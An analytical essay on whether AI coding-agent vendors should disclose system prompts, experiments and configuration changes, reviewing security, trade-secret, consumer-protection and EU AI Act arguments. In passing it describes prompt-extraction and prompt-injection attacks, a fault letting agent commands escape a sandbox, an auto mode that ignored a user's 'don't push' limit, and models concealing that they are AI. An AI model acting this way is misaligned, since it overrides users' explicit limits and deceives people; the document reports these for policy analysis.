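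Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of the index's safety fields, yet it also accounts for most of the recorded cases of hidden configuration. Both can be true because the fields cover topics such as guardrails, sandboxing, third-party testing and known incidents, but not whether the vendor announces prompt changes or runs experiments on users.

An index can also go out of date quickly. Staufer and colleagues recorded that terminal coding agents asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files. Less than eight months later, new Claude Code sessions on several plans no longer did so by default. A system card written at launch can go out of date in the same way if the vendor keeps changing the configuration.

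### Would publication help attackers?

Vendors seldom explain in public why they withhold prompts. UCSF's page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* mentions "valid concerns about security and misuse", but this is a customer's account, not OpenAI's. Neumann and colleagues also list protecting proprietary methods and keeping guardrails consistent as reasons. Their survey of 109 users found overwhelming support for more transparency, though people who want access to a prompt may not read it.

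The security concern is that someone who knows exactly how a vendor worded a restriction can look for gaps in it. The risk is greater with agents because they also read web pages and files written by strangers. An attacker who has seen the system prompt could write a page that imitates its style, hoping the agent will mistake the page for instructions.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, treats prompt leakage as a serious risk but rejects secrecy as the solution. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025) gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose prompt mentions a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. An attacker who reads the prompt may try to get around the limit. OWASP recommends enforcing such controls outside the model, where persuading the chatbot can't bypass them. It also notes that attackers can work out many of a system's restrictions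 just by using it. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, the security researcher rharang goes further and writes of system prompts, "They are basically public. Just publish them."

OWASP still has the risk on its list. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition renamed it "hidden context exposure" and widened it to any text that the user isn't meant to see but an attacker can read back. The same edition moved excessive agency, which includes giving an agent more power than it needs, up to third place.

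The best reply to the security argument is probably what vendors already disclose. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI let anyone read the prompts of agents that run commands on people's computers. Claude Code lets users see the rules its safety classifier applies, which would surely help an attacker more than instructions about the length of answers. Publication could still hurt a vendor that relies on prompt text to stop dangerous actions, but that reliance is already a security problem.

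### Are prompts trade secrets?

US law protects information as a trade secret if it has value because others don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. The owner must also take reasonable steps to keep it secret. No court is known to have decided whether a system prompt qualifies.

The closest case began in February 2025, when OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued its rival Pathway Medical. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), OpenEvidence accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to access its tool and then getting it to reveal its system prompts. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence had failed to identify any trade secret.

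The judge never ruled on the point. OpenEvidence dropped its suit against Pathway in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. It planned to pursue the same allegations in another of its cases, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later it settled a third case, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). That left the suit against Doximity. Doximity had asked the court in September 2025 to dismiss it, and Law360 listed no ruling on that request as of March 2026.

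Lawyers can argue either way about whether a prompt is a trade secret. Gershenson and Pope (2026) point out in *Trade Secrets 2026* that a company can keep its source code as a trade secret even after selling the finished program to the public. But a buyer can't normally get the source code by asking the program for it, while a user with a login may be able to get a prompt that way. A court might therefore find that the prompt was readily ascertainable and so not a trade secret, or it might decide that tricking a chatbot is not a proper means of getting it.

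The commercial worry behind the legal one is reasonable, because competitors do copy each other. Grok Build contains tools that xAI adapted from OpenAI's Codex and from OpenCode, apparently in line with their licenses. Being copied hurts OpenAI less than it would some vendors, since OpenAI mainly sells access to its models. A company that builds its product on other companies' models may have little to protect besides its prompts and harness.

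This is a good argument against forcing vendors to publish complete prompts. It doesn't justify keeping an agent's behavior secret, because competitors can observe that with an ordinary subscription. If Cursor's agent stopped asking before it deleted files, rivals would find out within a day, perhaps before most customers did.

### Would publication help people evade detection?

Some hidden configuration exists to catch misuse, and a detection rule becomes less useful once the people it targets can read it. Anthropic is not the only vendor with this problem. According to Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, OpenAI told a congressional committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

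I find this the most convincing reason to keep the details of detection secret, such as which signals the vendor looks for and how many trigger a ban. A determined attacker may discover a rule anyway, but the vendor catches a few more careless attackers each week the rule stays secret.

But this argument covers only a small part of an agent's configuration. An unauthorized reseller gains nothing from learning that plans have become shorter or that the agent now asks fewer questions. A vendor can also admit that it checks for resellers without listing the signals it looks for. Anthropic did not do this when it hid its time-zone check in the system prompt.

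The hardest case would be a vendor that quietly gave suspected abusers a weaker or more restricted agent. Telling the suspects would defeat the purpose. But any method of detecting abusers will sometimes flag honest customers, who would get worse results and have no way to find out why. It would make sense for an auditor to examine the detection rule and its error rate.

### Would publication slow vendors down?

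A vendor can rewrite a prompt in minutes, far faster than it can retrain a model, and this speed can protect users. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. A rule requiring 30 days' notice of every edit would have delayed that fix.

A vendor can publish a prompt edit when it takes effect or shortly afterwards, as xAI did in July 2025 while dealing with an emergency. Companies that keep their prompts in version control, as most software companies would, could largely automate publishing the edit history.

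Changing prompts quickly also carries risks. Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their system prompts. According to xAI, both Grok incidents in early 2025 began with an unauthorized edit. Engineers might review changes more carefully if they expected outsiders to read them, but this is a guess, and the July incident happened after xAI had started publishing its prompts.

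The volume of changes is a bigger obstacle to disclosure. A vendor may adjust dozens of prompts and feature flags in a week, and few users would want to hear about all of them. A separate question is whether notifying users would spoil the vendor's experiments.

### Leaks don't replace publication

Secret prompts often become public. Enthusiasts maintain large collections of leaked prompts, and OWASP links to several. Anthropic accidentally published much of Claude Code's source in March 2026. Secrecy therefore mostly hides prompts from people who don't look for them, a group that includes nearly all ordinary customers but few serious attackers.

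Leaks are also unreliable. Willison could not confirm the text of GPT-5's hidden prompt. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its system prompt. Willison noted that the apparent refusal might have been a display bug, and that text that looked like the prompt might have come from a web search. A leaked prompt may also be old, incomplete or used in only one arm of an experiment, and only the vendor can say which text is in use and for whom.

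### The wording and the effect

Most of these arguments defend the exact text of a prompt or the details of a detection rule. They have much less force against telling users what a change does to approvals, plans and explanations. In the recorded cases the two are easy to separate:

| Case | What the vendor could have told users | What it could have kept secret |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-length test | Some plans are limited to 40 lines | The prompt text in each arm |
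| 25-word limit | The agent explains less between steps | The wording of the instruction |
| Auto mode | A classifier, not the user, reviews most commands | The classifier's full prompt |
| Reseller check | The software checks for unauthorized resellers | The signals and how it encodes them |

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it did what the table suggests and described what the classifier would review, what the classifier was meant to block and how often it had failed in tests. No disaster is known to have followed. Anthropic's April release notes didn't include a sentence about shorter explanations, though one would have revealed far less to an attacker than the auto mode description did.

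Sometimes disclosing the effect alone would help an attacker. If Anthropic had not yet fixed the fault that let Claude Code's commands escape the sandbox when it announced it, the announcement would have shown attackers what to exploit. Security researchers usually give the vendor time to release a fix before they publish the details of such a fault. That justifies a delay of days or weeks, and only for faults, because a vendor that has deliberately reduced what its agent asks or shows has nothing to fix before disclosing the change.

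## Does consumer protection law require vendors to disclose configuration?

No consumer law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically requires vendors to publish system prompts or announce experiments. But all three ban misleading people about a product, and a vendor can sometimes mislead by staying silent. An EU rule on changing a digital service after the customer has signed up comes closest to requiring notice when an agent's configuration changes.

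### Deception in American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive when it meets three conditions:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
- It would mislead a consumer who acts reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about the product.

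The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive, or that any particular person was deceived. When a company aims a product at one group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. For a coding agent that runs in a terminal, that person is probably a programmer. Programmers expect software to change, but may not expect two copies of the same version to follow different instructions.

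Silence is harder to challenge under consumer protection law than a false statement. In a 1984 case against the tractor maker International Harvester, the FTC distinguished half-truths from pure omissions. A half-truth misleads because of what it leaves out, and the FTC treats it as deceptive. In a pure omission, the company says nothing about the subject at all. The FTC generally doesn't treat pure omissions as deceptive, since buyers can hold any number of mistaken beliefs that no seller has encouraged. International Harvester knew that some of its tractors could spray hot fuel at a person who opened the fuel cap, and it had not warned customers adequately. The Commission found this unfair but not deceptive.

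Most unannounced changes to agents' prompts look like pure omissions, so a complainant would first have to find a statement that the vendor made misleading by failing to disclose the change.

### Unfairness

A practice is unfair under the FTC Act if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The injury is usually lost money or a risk to health or safety. Small losses can add up to a substantial injury if enough people suffer them, but trivial or speculative harm doesn't count.

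In the 1980s, the pest-control company Orkin lost an unfairness case for raising its annual fee after the sale. It had sold more than 200,000 contracts that fixed the fee for the life of the building. Each customer lost a small amount, but the total was over $7 million. The parallel with agents is limited because Orkin's contracts had promised the old price, whereas vendors rarely promise how an agent will be instructed.

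A vendor that loses a case may still pay little. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away the agency's main way of winning refunds in court. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, though many can sue under similar state laws.

### What the FTC said about AI in 2026

The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers an AI system's output against their reasonable expectations. Under this theory, some hidden configuration would be deceptive, though the company may be able to avoid deceiving consumers by telling the truth about what its model is meant to do.

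The theory depends on advertising. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence that they have long presented their products as giving the best and most reliable answer possible "within technical and resource constraints." If a court accepted that, the marketing would count as the statement that most complaints about hidden prompts lack, and staying silent about a steering instruction would make that statement a half-truth.

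The proposal, however, is about the accuracy of answers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces it to an executive order that told the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies when developers alter outputs to comply with state laws. An agent that stops asking before it runs a command hasn't given anyone an inaccurate answer, and a vendor that shortens explanations to save computing power could cite the words "resource constraints".

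The proposal may not survive in this form. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) objects that the proposal identifies no deceived consumers and that, under Supreme Court precedent, choosing what to present is protected editing. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the Commission to withdraw it, arguing that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. These free-speech objections are strongest when a prompt shapes opinions and have less force against a rule about whether an agent asks before deleting files, because that behavior is hard to describe as editorial judgment. The comment period ended on July 31, and no final version is known.

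At a Reuters event on September 25, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that existing consumer protection law should come before any new legislation, and rejected the idea that a company can blame its agent for what the agent does. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs showing who authorized a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs could help an investigator establish which configuration a user had received, but keeping them wouldn't inform the user at the time.

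The following week, reports said the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the investigation reportedly focuses on agents' safety controls, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. The inquiry into safety controls could cover permission settings.

An unfairness case over a prompt seems unlikely while Ferguson leads the FTC, unless someone can document the harm. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalized Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson argued that unfairness requires proof of substantial, unavoidable injury. By the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the FTC had set the order aside.

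### Misleading omissions in the EU

EU law makes it easier to challenge a vendor's failure to disclose. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a company misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs, in context, to make an informed "transactional decision", and if the omission is likely to lead that consumer to decide differently. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission.

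There is no general exception for pure omissions, so a regulator can start from what the consumer needed to know. It doesn't first have to find a statement that the vendor's silence made misleading.

Transactional decisions include whether to buy a product and whether to keep it, so a subscriber who lets Claude Code renew for another month is making one. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the 2005 directive applies before, during and after a transaction. A vendor therefore can't defend itself by saying that its description of the agent was accurate when the customer subscribed.

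The difficult part is showing that the missing fact would probably have changed the decision of the average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed and attentive. Few people would cancel a subscription over the wording of a system prompt, but more might if they learned that the agent had stopped showing them part of what it planned to do.

### Changing a service after the sale

Article 19 of Directive (EU) 2019/770, the EU's law on contracts for digital content and services, covers services supplied over a period of time, such as subscriptions. A company may change the service beyond what it must do to keep the service working as the contract requires, but only if it meets these conditions:

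1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The company informs the consumer of the change in a clear and comprehensible way.
4. If the change harms the consumer's access or use in more than a minor way, the company also tells them reasonably far in advance, in a form they can keep, such as an email. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

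The company can avoid the right to end the contract by letting the consumer keep the unchanged service at no extra cost.

The third condition is the important one for agents because, read literally, it requires the company to inform consumers of even harmless changes. A line in a changelog with fifty other entries may not be enough. In practice, companies don't give notice when they move a button, and a court would probably look for some effect on the features of the service before requiring it. No court is known to have applied Article 19 to an agent's prompt.

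When Anthropic cut default reasoning effort in March 2026, it notified users with a dialog and let them switch back to high effort, which is roughly what Article 19 requires. It gave no such notice of the 25-word limit in April. Anthropic could argue that four days of shorter explanations did only minor harm, but that would address only the fourth condition.

Vendors reserve more freedom than this in their terms. In late 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms let the company modify its services at any time without notice. OpenAI's terms listed reasons for changes, including legal requirements, safety and the ordinary development of its services. The company promised 30 days' notice of any change to the terms that would materially harm users, but not of changes to the product.

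| Question | Article 19 | Anthropic's consumer terms, late 2025 | OpenAI's terms, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company need a reason to change the service? | Yes, a valid one stated in the contract | No | The terms give broad examples |
| Must it tell the user about a change to the service? | Yes | No, though it says it will try to give notice before ending a service | No general promise |
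| Can the user leave because of a change? | Yes, free of charge, if the harm is more than minor | By canceling in the ordinary way | By canceling in the ordinary way |

A contract can't take these rights away from EU consumers, so a clause allowing any change without notice doesn't bind them where it conflicts with Article 19. The directive doesn't define a valid reason, but its preamble gives examples, such as adapting to new technology or to more users. A vendor that shortened an agent's output because demand had outgrown its computing power might therefore have a valid reason if the contract mentioned it, but it would still have to tell its customers.

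### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, COM(2026) 1100. It is not yet law. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, cite a timetable under which the regulation would be fully binding by 2030.

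The proposal carries over the existing rules on misleading omissions. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that Article 3(3) would also expressly count continuing to use a service as a transactional decision. This matters for subscriptions because a user could then complain that a hidden change had kept them using an agent they would otherwise have dropped, even if no payment was due at the time.

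Article 10 would ban online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise materially distort their economic behavior. A similar ban already applies to online platforms, but this one would cover every trader with an online interface. An approval screen designed to conceal risky steps could well fall under it.

Article 26 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act covers only agents that make contracts for consumers. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), before using such an agent, a consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only those that meet criteria they set, such as a maximum price, or let the agent act alone. Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* adds that the company would have to send the consumer a lasting record of the choice, and that the consumer could change the choice at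 any time.

Article 26's requirement of an express choice is stricter than anything that now governs coding agents. Anthropic's August switch to auto mode applied to people who had set no default. Under Article 26, the vendor of a shopping agent would need the user's express choice before the agent could start in such a mode. But the article wouldn't give Claude Code's users the same choice about ordinary commands, because running a test or deleting a file doesn't conclude a contract.

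Under one provision, if a company is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and ask the consumer for confirmation, even if the consumer had chosen full autonomy. A vendor could still keep the text of its prompt secret, but it could not instruct a shopping agent to favor a sponsor without telling the consumer.

The proposal relies heavily on users to manage their own settings. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) criticizes this approach in the proposal's rules on addictive features such as autoplay, which mostly require an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly out of concern for business models. The same criticism applies when a vendor tells users that an agent has become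 more autonomous and leaves them to turn the change off, since most people kept the default effort level when Anthropic lowered it.

*EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that companies could face fines of up to 6% of their annual global turnover. These fines would come from a separate enforcement reform, which is also only a proposal.

### The British guidance

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published guidance on AI agents in March 2026, mainly for businesses that use agents to deal with customers. Its examples include a shop whose agent handles refunds and a company whose agent runs a marketing campaign. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* likewise describes it as a guide for businesses deploying agents. The guidance contains much less about vendors that sell agents to the people who will use them.

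The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are as responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. They should give customers the information they need to make informed decisions and not overstate what the agent can do. Businesses that break consumer law can be fined up to 10% of worldwide turnover. According to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, the guidance has no statutory force but clearly indicates how the CMA would enforce the law.

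The CMA's guidance is that if an agent keeps giving customers wrong information, the business should quickly refine its prompts. The CMA also recommends A/B testing to evaluate an agent before deployment. The guidance doesn't mention telling customers about prompt changes or tests. It comes closest to requiring disclosure of configuration in its example of a service that uses an agent to find deals. The service should disclose how much of the market it searches, how it ranks the results and any links it has with suppliers.

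The guidance could still lead to more disclosure indirectly. Suppose a shop buys a refund agent from a vendor, and the vendor changes a default so that the agent stops checking the shop's extended returns policy. The shop is responsible for any refunds the agent wrongly refuses, so it has a strong reason to insist that the vendor announce such changes. The CMA also advises businesses to discuss compliance with their suppliers.

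A vendor that sells an agent directly to consumers is also a trader under the same British law, which bans misleading omissions much as EU law does. But the UK never adopted Article 19. Its Consumer Rights Act 2015 lets a company change digital content if the contract allows it and the changed version still meets the required standards of quality and description. The Act imposes no general duty to announce the change.

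### Apple's slowed iPhones

The closest precedent is an iPhone update that Apple released in January 2017. It reduced the performance of some models when their batteries had worn out, to stop the phones from shutting down unexpectedly. Apple eventually mentioned better power management in the release notes, but not the reduced performance.

Outsiders found the slowdown by measuring phone speeds. In December 2017 a Reddit user reported that an iPhone had become faster after a battery replacement, and the developer of a popular speed test then published results showing unusual clusters of slow phones. Apple confirmed the cause within days, apologized and cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29. A later update let users see their battery's condition and turn off the slowdown.

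French authorities fined Apple €25 million in February 2020 for misleading consumers by omission, because it had not told them that software updates could slow their phones. Many could not return to the earlier software and, according to the French consumer authority, had to replace the battery or the phone. A campaign group had accused Apple of slowing phones to sell new ones, but the fine was not for that. Apple agreed to pay the fine and to publish a notice on its French website for a month.

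In the United States, Apple agreed in 2020 to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a class action, then another $113 million to settle with more than thirty states. It admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement with the states also required Apple to provide truthful information about battery health and performance.

The British remedy was the most relevant to agents. In 2019 Apple formally promised the CMA that it would clearly notify iPhone users if a future update materially changed how power management affected their phones. Apple didn't have to publish its code or announce every adjustment.

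Apple's update resembles a change to an agent's configuration in that the company keeps control of the product after the sale and may have a sensible reason for the change, while the customer notices that something is worse and can't tell why. But iPhone owners had receipts for batteries and new phones, and few agent users could show a loss so clearly. The French and American cases also ended in settlements, so they don't establish how a court would rule on a similar omission.

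### The forty-line plan under each test

All of these rules are hard to apply to Anthropic's March 2026 test, whose strictest arm capped Claude Code's plans at 40 lines for a few thousand users.

A user could argue that by offering a mode built around approving a plan, Anthropic implies that the plan will be complete enough to judge. If the agent leaves out steps to stay under a limit, the user approves work they haven't seen, and the promise that they can check it first becomes a half-truth.

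Anthropic could reply that the agent did write a plan and wait. It is not known to have promised plans of any particular length, and in December 2025 the prompt already asked for plans short enough to scan quickly. On this view, the cap only made an existing preference firmer.

Anthropic didn't tell users that they were in an experiment, or that some of them had a limit on the number of lines in their plans. The limit matters more under consumer law, because it affected what users could check. They couldn't tell whether a plan was short because the task was simple or because the agent had run out of permitted lines.

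**Was it material?** Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which is good evidence that they read and act on them. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC also presumes that an omission is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that an ordinary consumer needed the information to evaluate the product. Anthropic ran the test because it thought plan length might affect how quickly people used up their paid allowance, so it evidently considered length important to the service.

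Anthropic's best defense is that it expected an improvement, which a consumer might have welcomed. Only one of the few thousand users in the strictest arm is known to have investigated, though others may have noticed a difference and blamed the model.

Nobody has shown that the shorter plans caused users any loss. If 3,000 people had each lost $10, half the monthly price of a $20 subscription, the total injury would be $30,000. If each had instead lost an hour of work worth $60, it would be $180,000. These figures are assumptions, and even the larger total is far below Orkin's $7 million.

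Anthropic has the data to compare how often people in each arm of the experiment rejected plans, interrupted the agent or undid its changes, and that comparison could settle this question. A regulator could demand those figures, but an individual user would have to sue to get them.

Unfairness also depends on whether users could have avoided the harm and whether the test's benefits outweighed it. Users could have avoided some of the harm by asking for more detail, but those who didn't know about the cap had no particular reason to ask, and the vendor's instruction might have overridden the request. The test could have helped users whose allowance ran out too soon. It did little to solve that problem, but a regulator should judge a test by what it could reasonably have been expected to achieve.

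The user's best claim under EU law probably rests on Article 19. Assuming that some of the affected users were consumers in the EU, it required Anthropic to inform them if the cap modified the service, whether or not it harmed them. Anthropic would answer that a temporary change in the style of one optional mode isn't a modification, since the length of a model's output varies from day to day anyway. I think the user's argument is stronger, because the cap deliberately set a fixed limit on a feature that people use to supervise the agent, which random variation doesn't do.

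| Rule | Hardest point for the user | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| US deception | Finding a statement that the silence made misleading | The user loses, though the half-truth argument is respectable |
| US unfairness | Proving substantial injury | The user loses on the public evidence |
| EU misleading omission | Showing that the average consumer would have decided differently | Uncertain |
| EU Article 19, duty to inform | Showing that the cap modified the service | The user may well win |
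| EU Article 19, right to leave | Showing more than minor harm | The user probably loses |
| UK misleading omission | Much the same as in the EU | Uncertain |

Other recorded cases would support a stronger complaint. In one, a fault made auto mode ignore instructions such as "don't push", so the agent crossed a limit the user had explicitly set. If unfinished code reached a customer's system as a result, the user could easily describe the injury.

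### Developers who are not consumers

Most of this protection covers only consumers, and many people who use coding agents aren't consumers in the legal sense. EU law defines a consumer as a person acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A hobbyist who uses Claude Code to build a game is a consumer, but a freelance programmer who uses it on a client's website isn't, even if both have the same $20 subscription and get the same 40-line plans.

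Many people use AI agents for both work and personal purposes. In a 2023 case about unfair contract terms, the EU's Court of Justice held that someone who signs a contract for mixed purposes can still be a consumer if the professional purpose doesn't predominate. British law similarly treats a person as a consumer if they are acting wholly or mainly outside their business. The developer who objected to the plan test called it a test on "my workflow", which suggests professional use but doesn't prove it.

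American law is more generous to small businesses. The FTC has long treated them as consumers under Section 5, so a freelancer or small firm could benefit from an FTC case about an agent. State laws differ. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, for example, covers only purchases for personal, family or household purposes, while the state's broader unfair competition law also lets businesses sue.

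Businesses in Europe have some protection too. The EU and the UK ban misleading advertising aimed at businesses, and France also applies its rules on misleading commercial practices to professional customers. German courts can strike out unfair standard terms even in contracts between companies. But advertising rules are little help when the advertisement was accurate and the product changed later, and Article 19 protects businesses only if a member state extends it to them.

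The remaining option is contract law. Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers are covered by its commercial terms, and a large customer may be able to negotiate a clause requiring notice of changes to permissions or plans. A freelancer on an individual plan has to accept the standard terms and, in most of the EU, has no consumer rights to challenge them with.

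## What do AI laws and government purchasing rules require?

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to explain how those systems work to "deployers", meaning people and organizations that use a system professionally. Deployers include a freelance programmer who has no consumer rights against a vendor, but not a hobbyist. A general coding agent usually isn't high-risk, so this duty usually doesn't apply to it.

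None of the AI-specific rules below expressly requires a vendor to tell ordinary users of a deployed AI agent about prompt changes or new experiments. Some do give a regulator or a government customer a way to see the system prompt.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, such as Anthropic for Claude Code. The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission says the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents, and that these rules depend on risk. Before the Act became law, officials estimated that it would impose no duties for 85% of AI systems.

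In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, partly because technical standards were late. The table gives the amended dates.

| Duty | Who owes it to whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider of a high-risk system, to deployers | December 2, 2027; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
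| Human oversight (Article 14) | Provider of a high-risk system, to deployers and their human overseers | The same dates |
| Telling people they are dealing with an AI (Article 50) | Provider, to the people who interact with the system | August 2, 2026 |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Provider of a general-purpose model, to regulators and to companies that build on the model | August 2, 2025; August 2, 2027, for models already on the market by then |
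| Consent to real-world testing (Articles 60 and 61) | Provider running the test, to the participants | August 2, 2026 |

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless the provider substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the exemption ends when the design changes significantly. Vendors rewrite agents' prompts every few weeks, and it is unclear how large a prompt change must be to end the exemption.

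### Instructions and human oversight

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions for a high-risk system to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover several topics, including the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the measures for human oversight, and any changes the provider planned in advance. Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The oversight must also suit the system's level of autonomy.

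Suppose a vendor sells an agent that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and a recruiter reads the agent's explanation of each ranking before rejecting anyone. The vendor then adds a line to the prompt that limits explanations to 25 words. The recruiter may no longer be able to interpret the rankings, and the instructions for use that describe this review are no longer correct. The vendor would have to restore the longer explanations, or give the recruiter another way to check the rankings and describe it in the instructions. It wouldn't have to show the prompt to the recruiter's employer.

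Permission prompts, plan screens and stop buttons in a high-risk agent would also count as oversight measures, so the provider would have to describe them in the instructions. A cut in default reasoning effort might belong there too, if it made the agent less accurate than deployers had reason to expect.

The Act is weaker on experiments. A provider may need to have the system reassessed after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A vendor could state at the outset that explanations may run from 50 to 200 words, show that recruiters can work with any length in that range, and later test different lengths from it. The employer would know the range but not which version its recruiters had.

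Providers of high-risk systems must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, including a description of relevant changes over the system's life. That description should probably include many prompt changes.

### Why a coding agent usually falls outside

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It does not include writing code or drafting emails.

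Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. Selling the same agent for deciding which programmers to promote, rather than for fixing tests, could therefore move it into the high-risk category. The July amendments made it harder to classify an office agent as a safety component, because systems used only for non-safety purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience no longer qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

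An agent marketed for general use could count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (May 2026) cover systems that providers present as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High Risk AI Systems* says a disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough if the marketing promotes the excluded uses, and applies this warning to enterprise copilots in particular.

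Read literally, this would make an office agent advertised for any kind of work high-risk from the start. But the draft isn't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

A customer can also bring an agent under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules by using it for a high-risk purpose. DLA Piper notes that the customer may then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The customer would have to accurately describe a system whose prompts another company controls and can change overnight. Article 25 requires the original vendor to help by providing information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A vendor that does so can therefore avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to hand over documentation.

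### Rules that cover ordinary agents too

Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required providers to make sure that people who interact directly with an AI system know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. It is obvious to a programmer who opens Claude Code, but it may not be to a stranger who exchanges emails with someone's agent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain the duty.

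Article 50 doesn't require the provider to explain how it has configured the AI, but a prompt can still cause a breach. Gausen and colleagues found that models almost never disclose that they are AIs when prompted not to. A vendor that shipped such a prompt could break the law because of the prompt's effect, but would have no duty to publish its wording.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The mark does not disclose the instructions the AI was following.

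Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. A vendor could well break this rule by giving its agent a secret goal like those in the experiments on shoppers and physicians. Giving the agent a shorter plan or a new default almost certainly wouldn't break it.

### The model's documentation and the harness's prompt

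Article 53 applies to the general-purpose model inside an agent. The model's provider must document how the model was trained and tested, and give regulators the documents on request. The provider must also publish a summary of the training data and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. These duties don't cover the prompts in the harness, because the harness is not part of the model.

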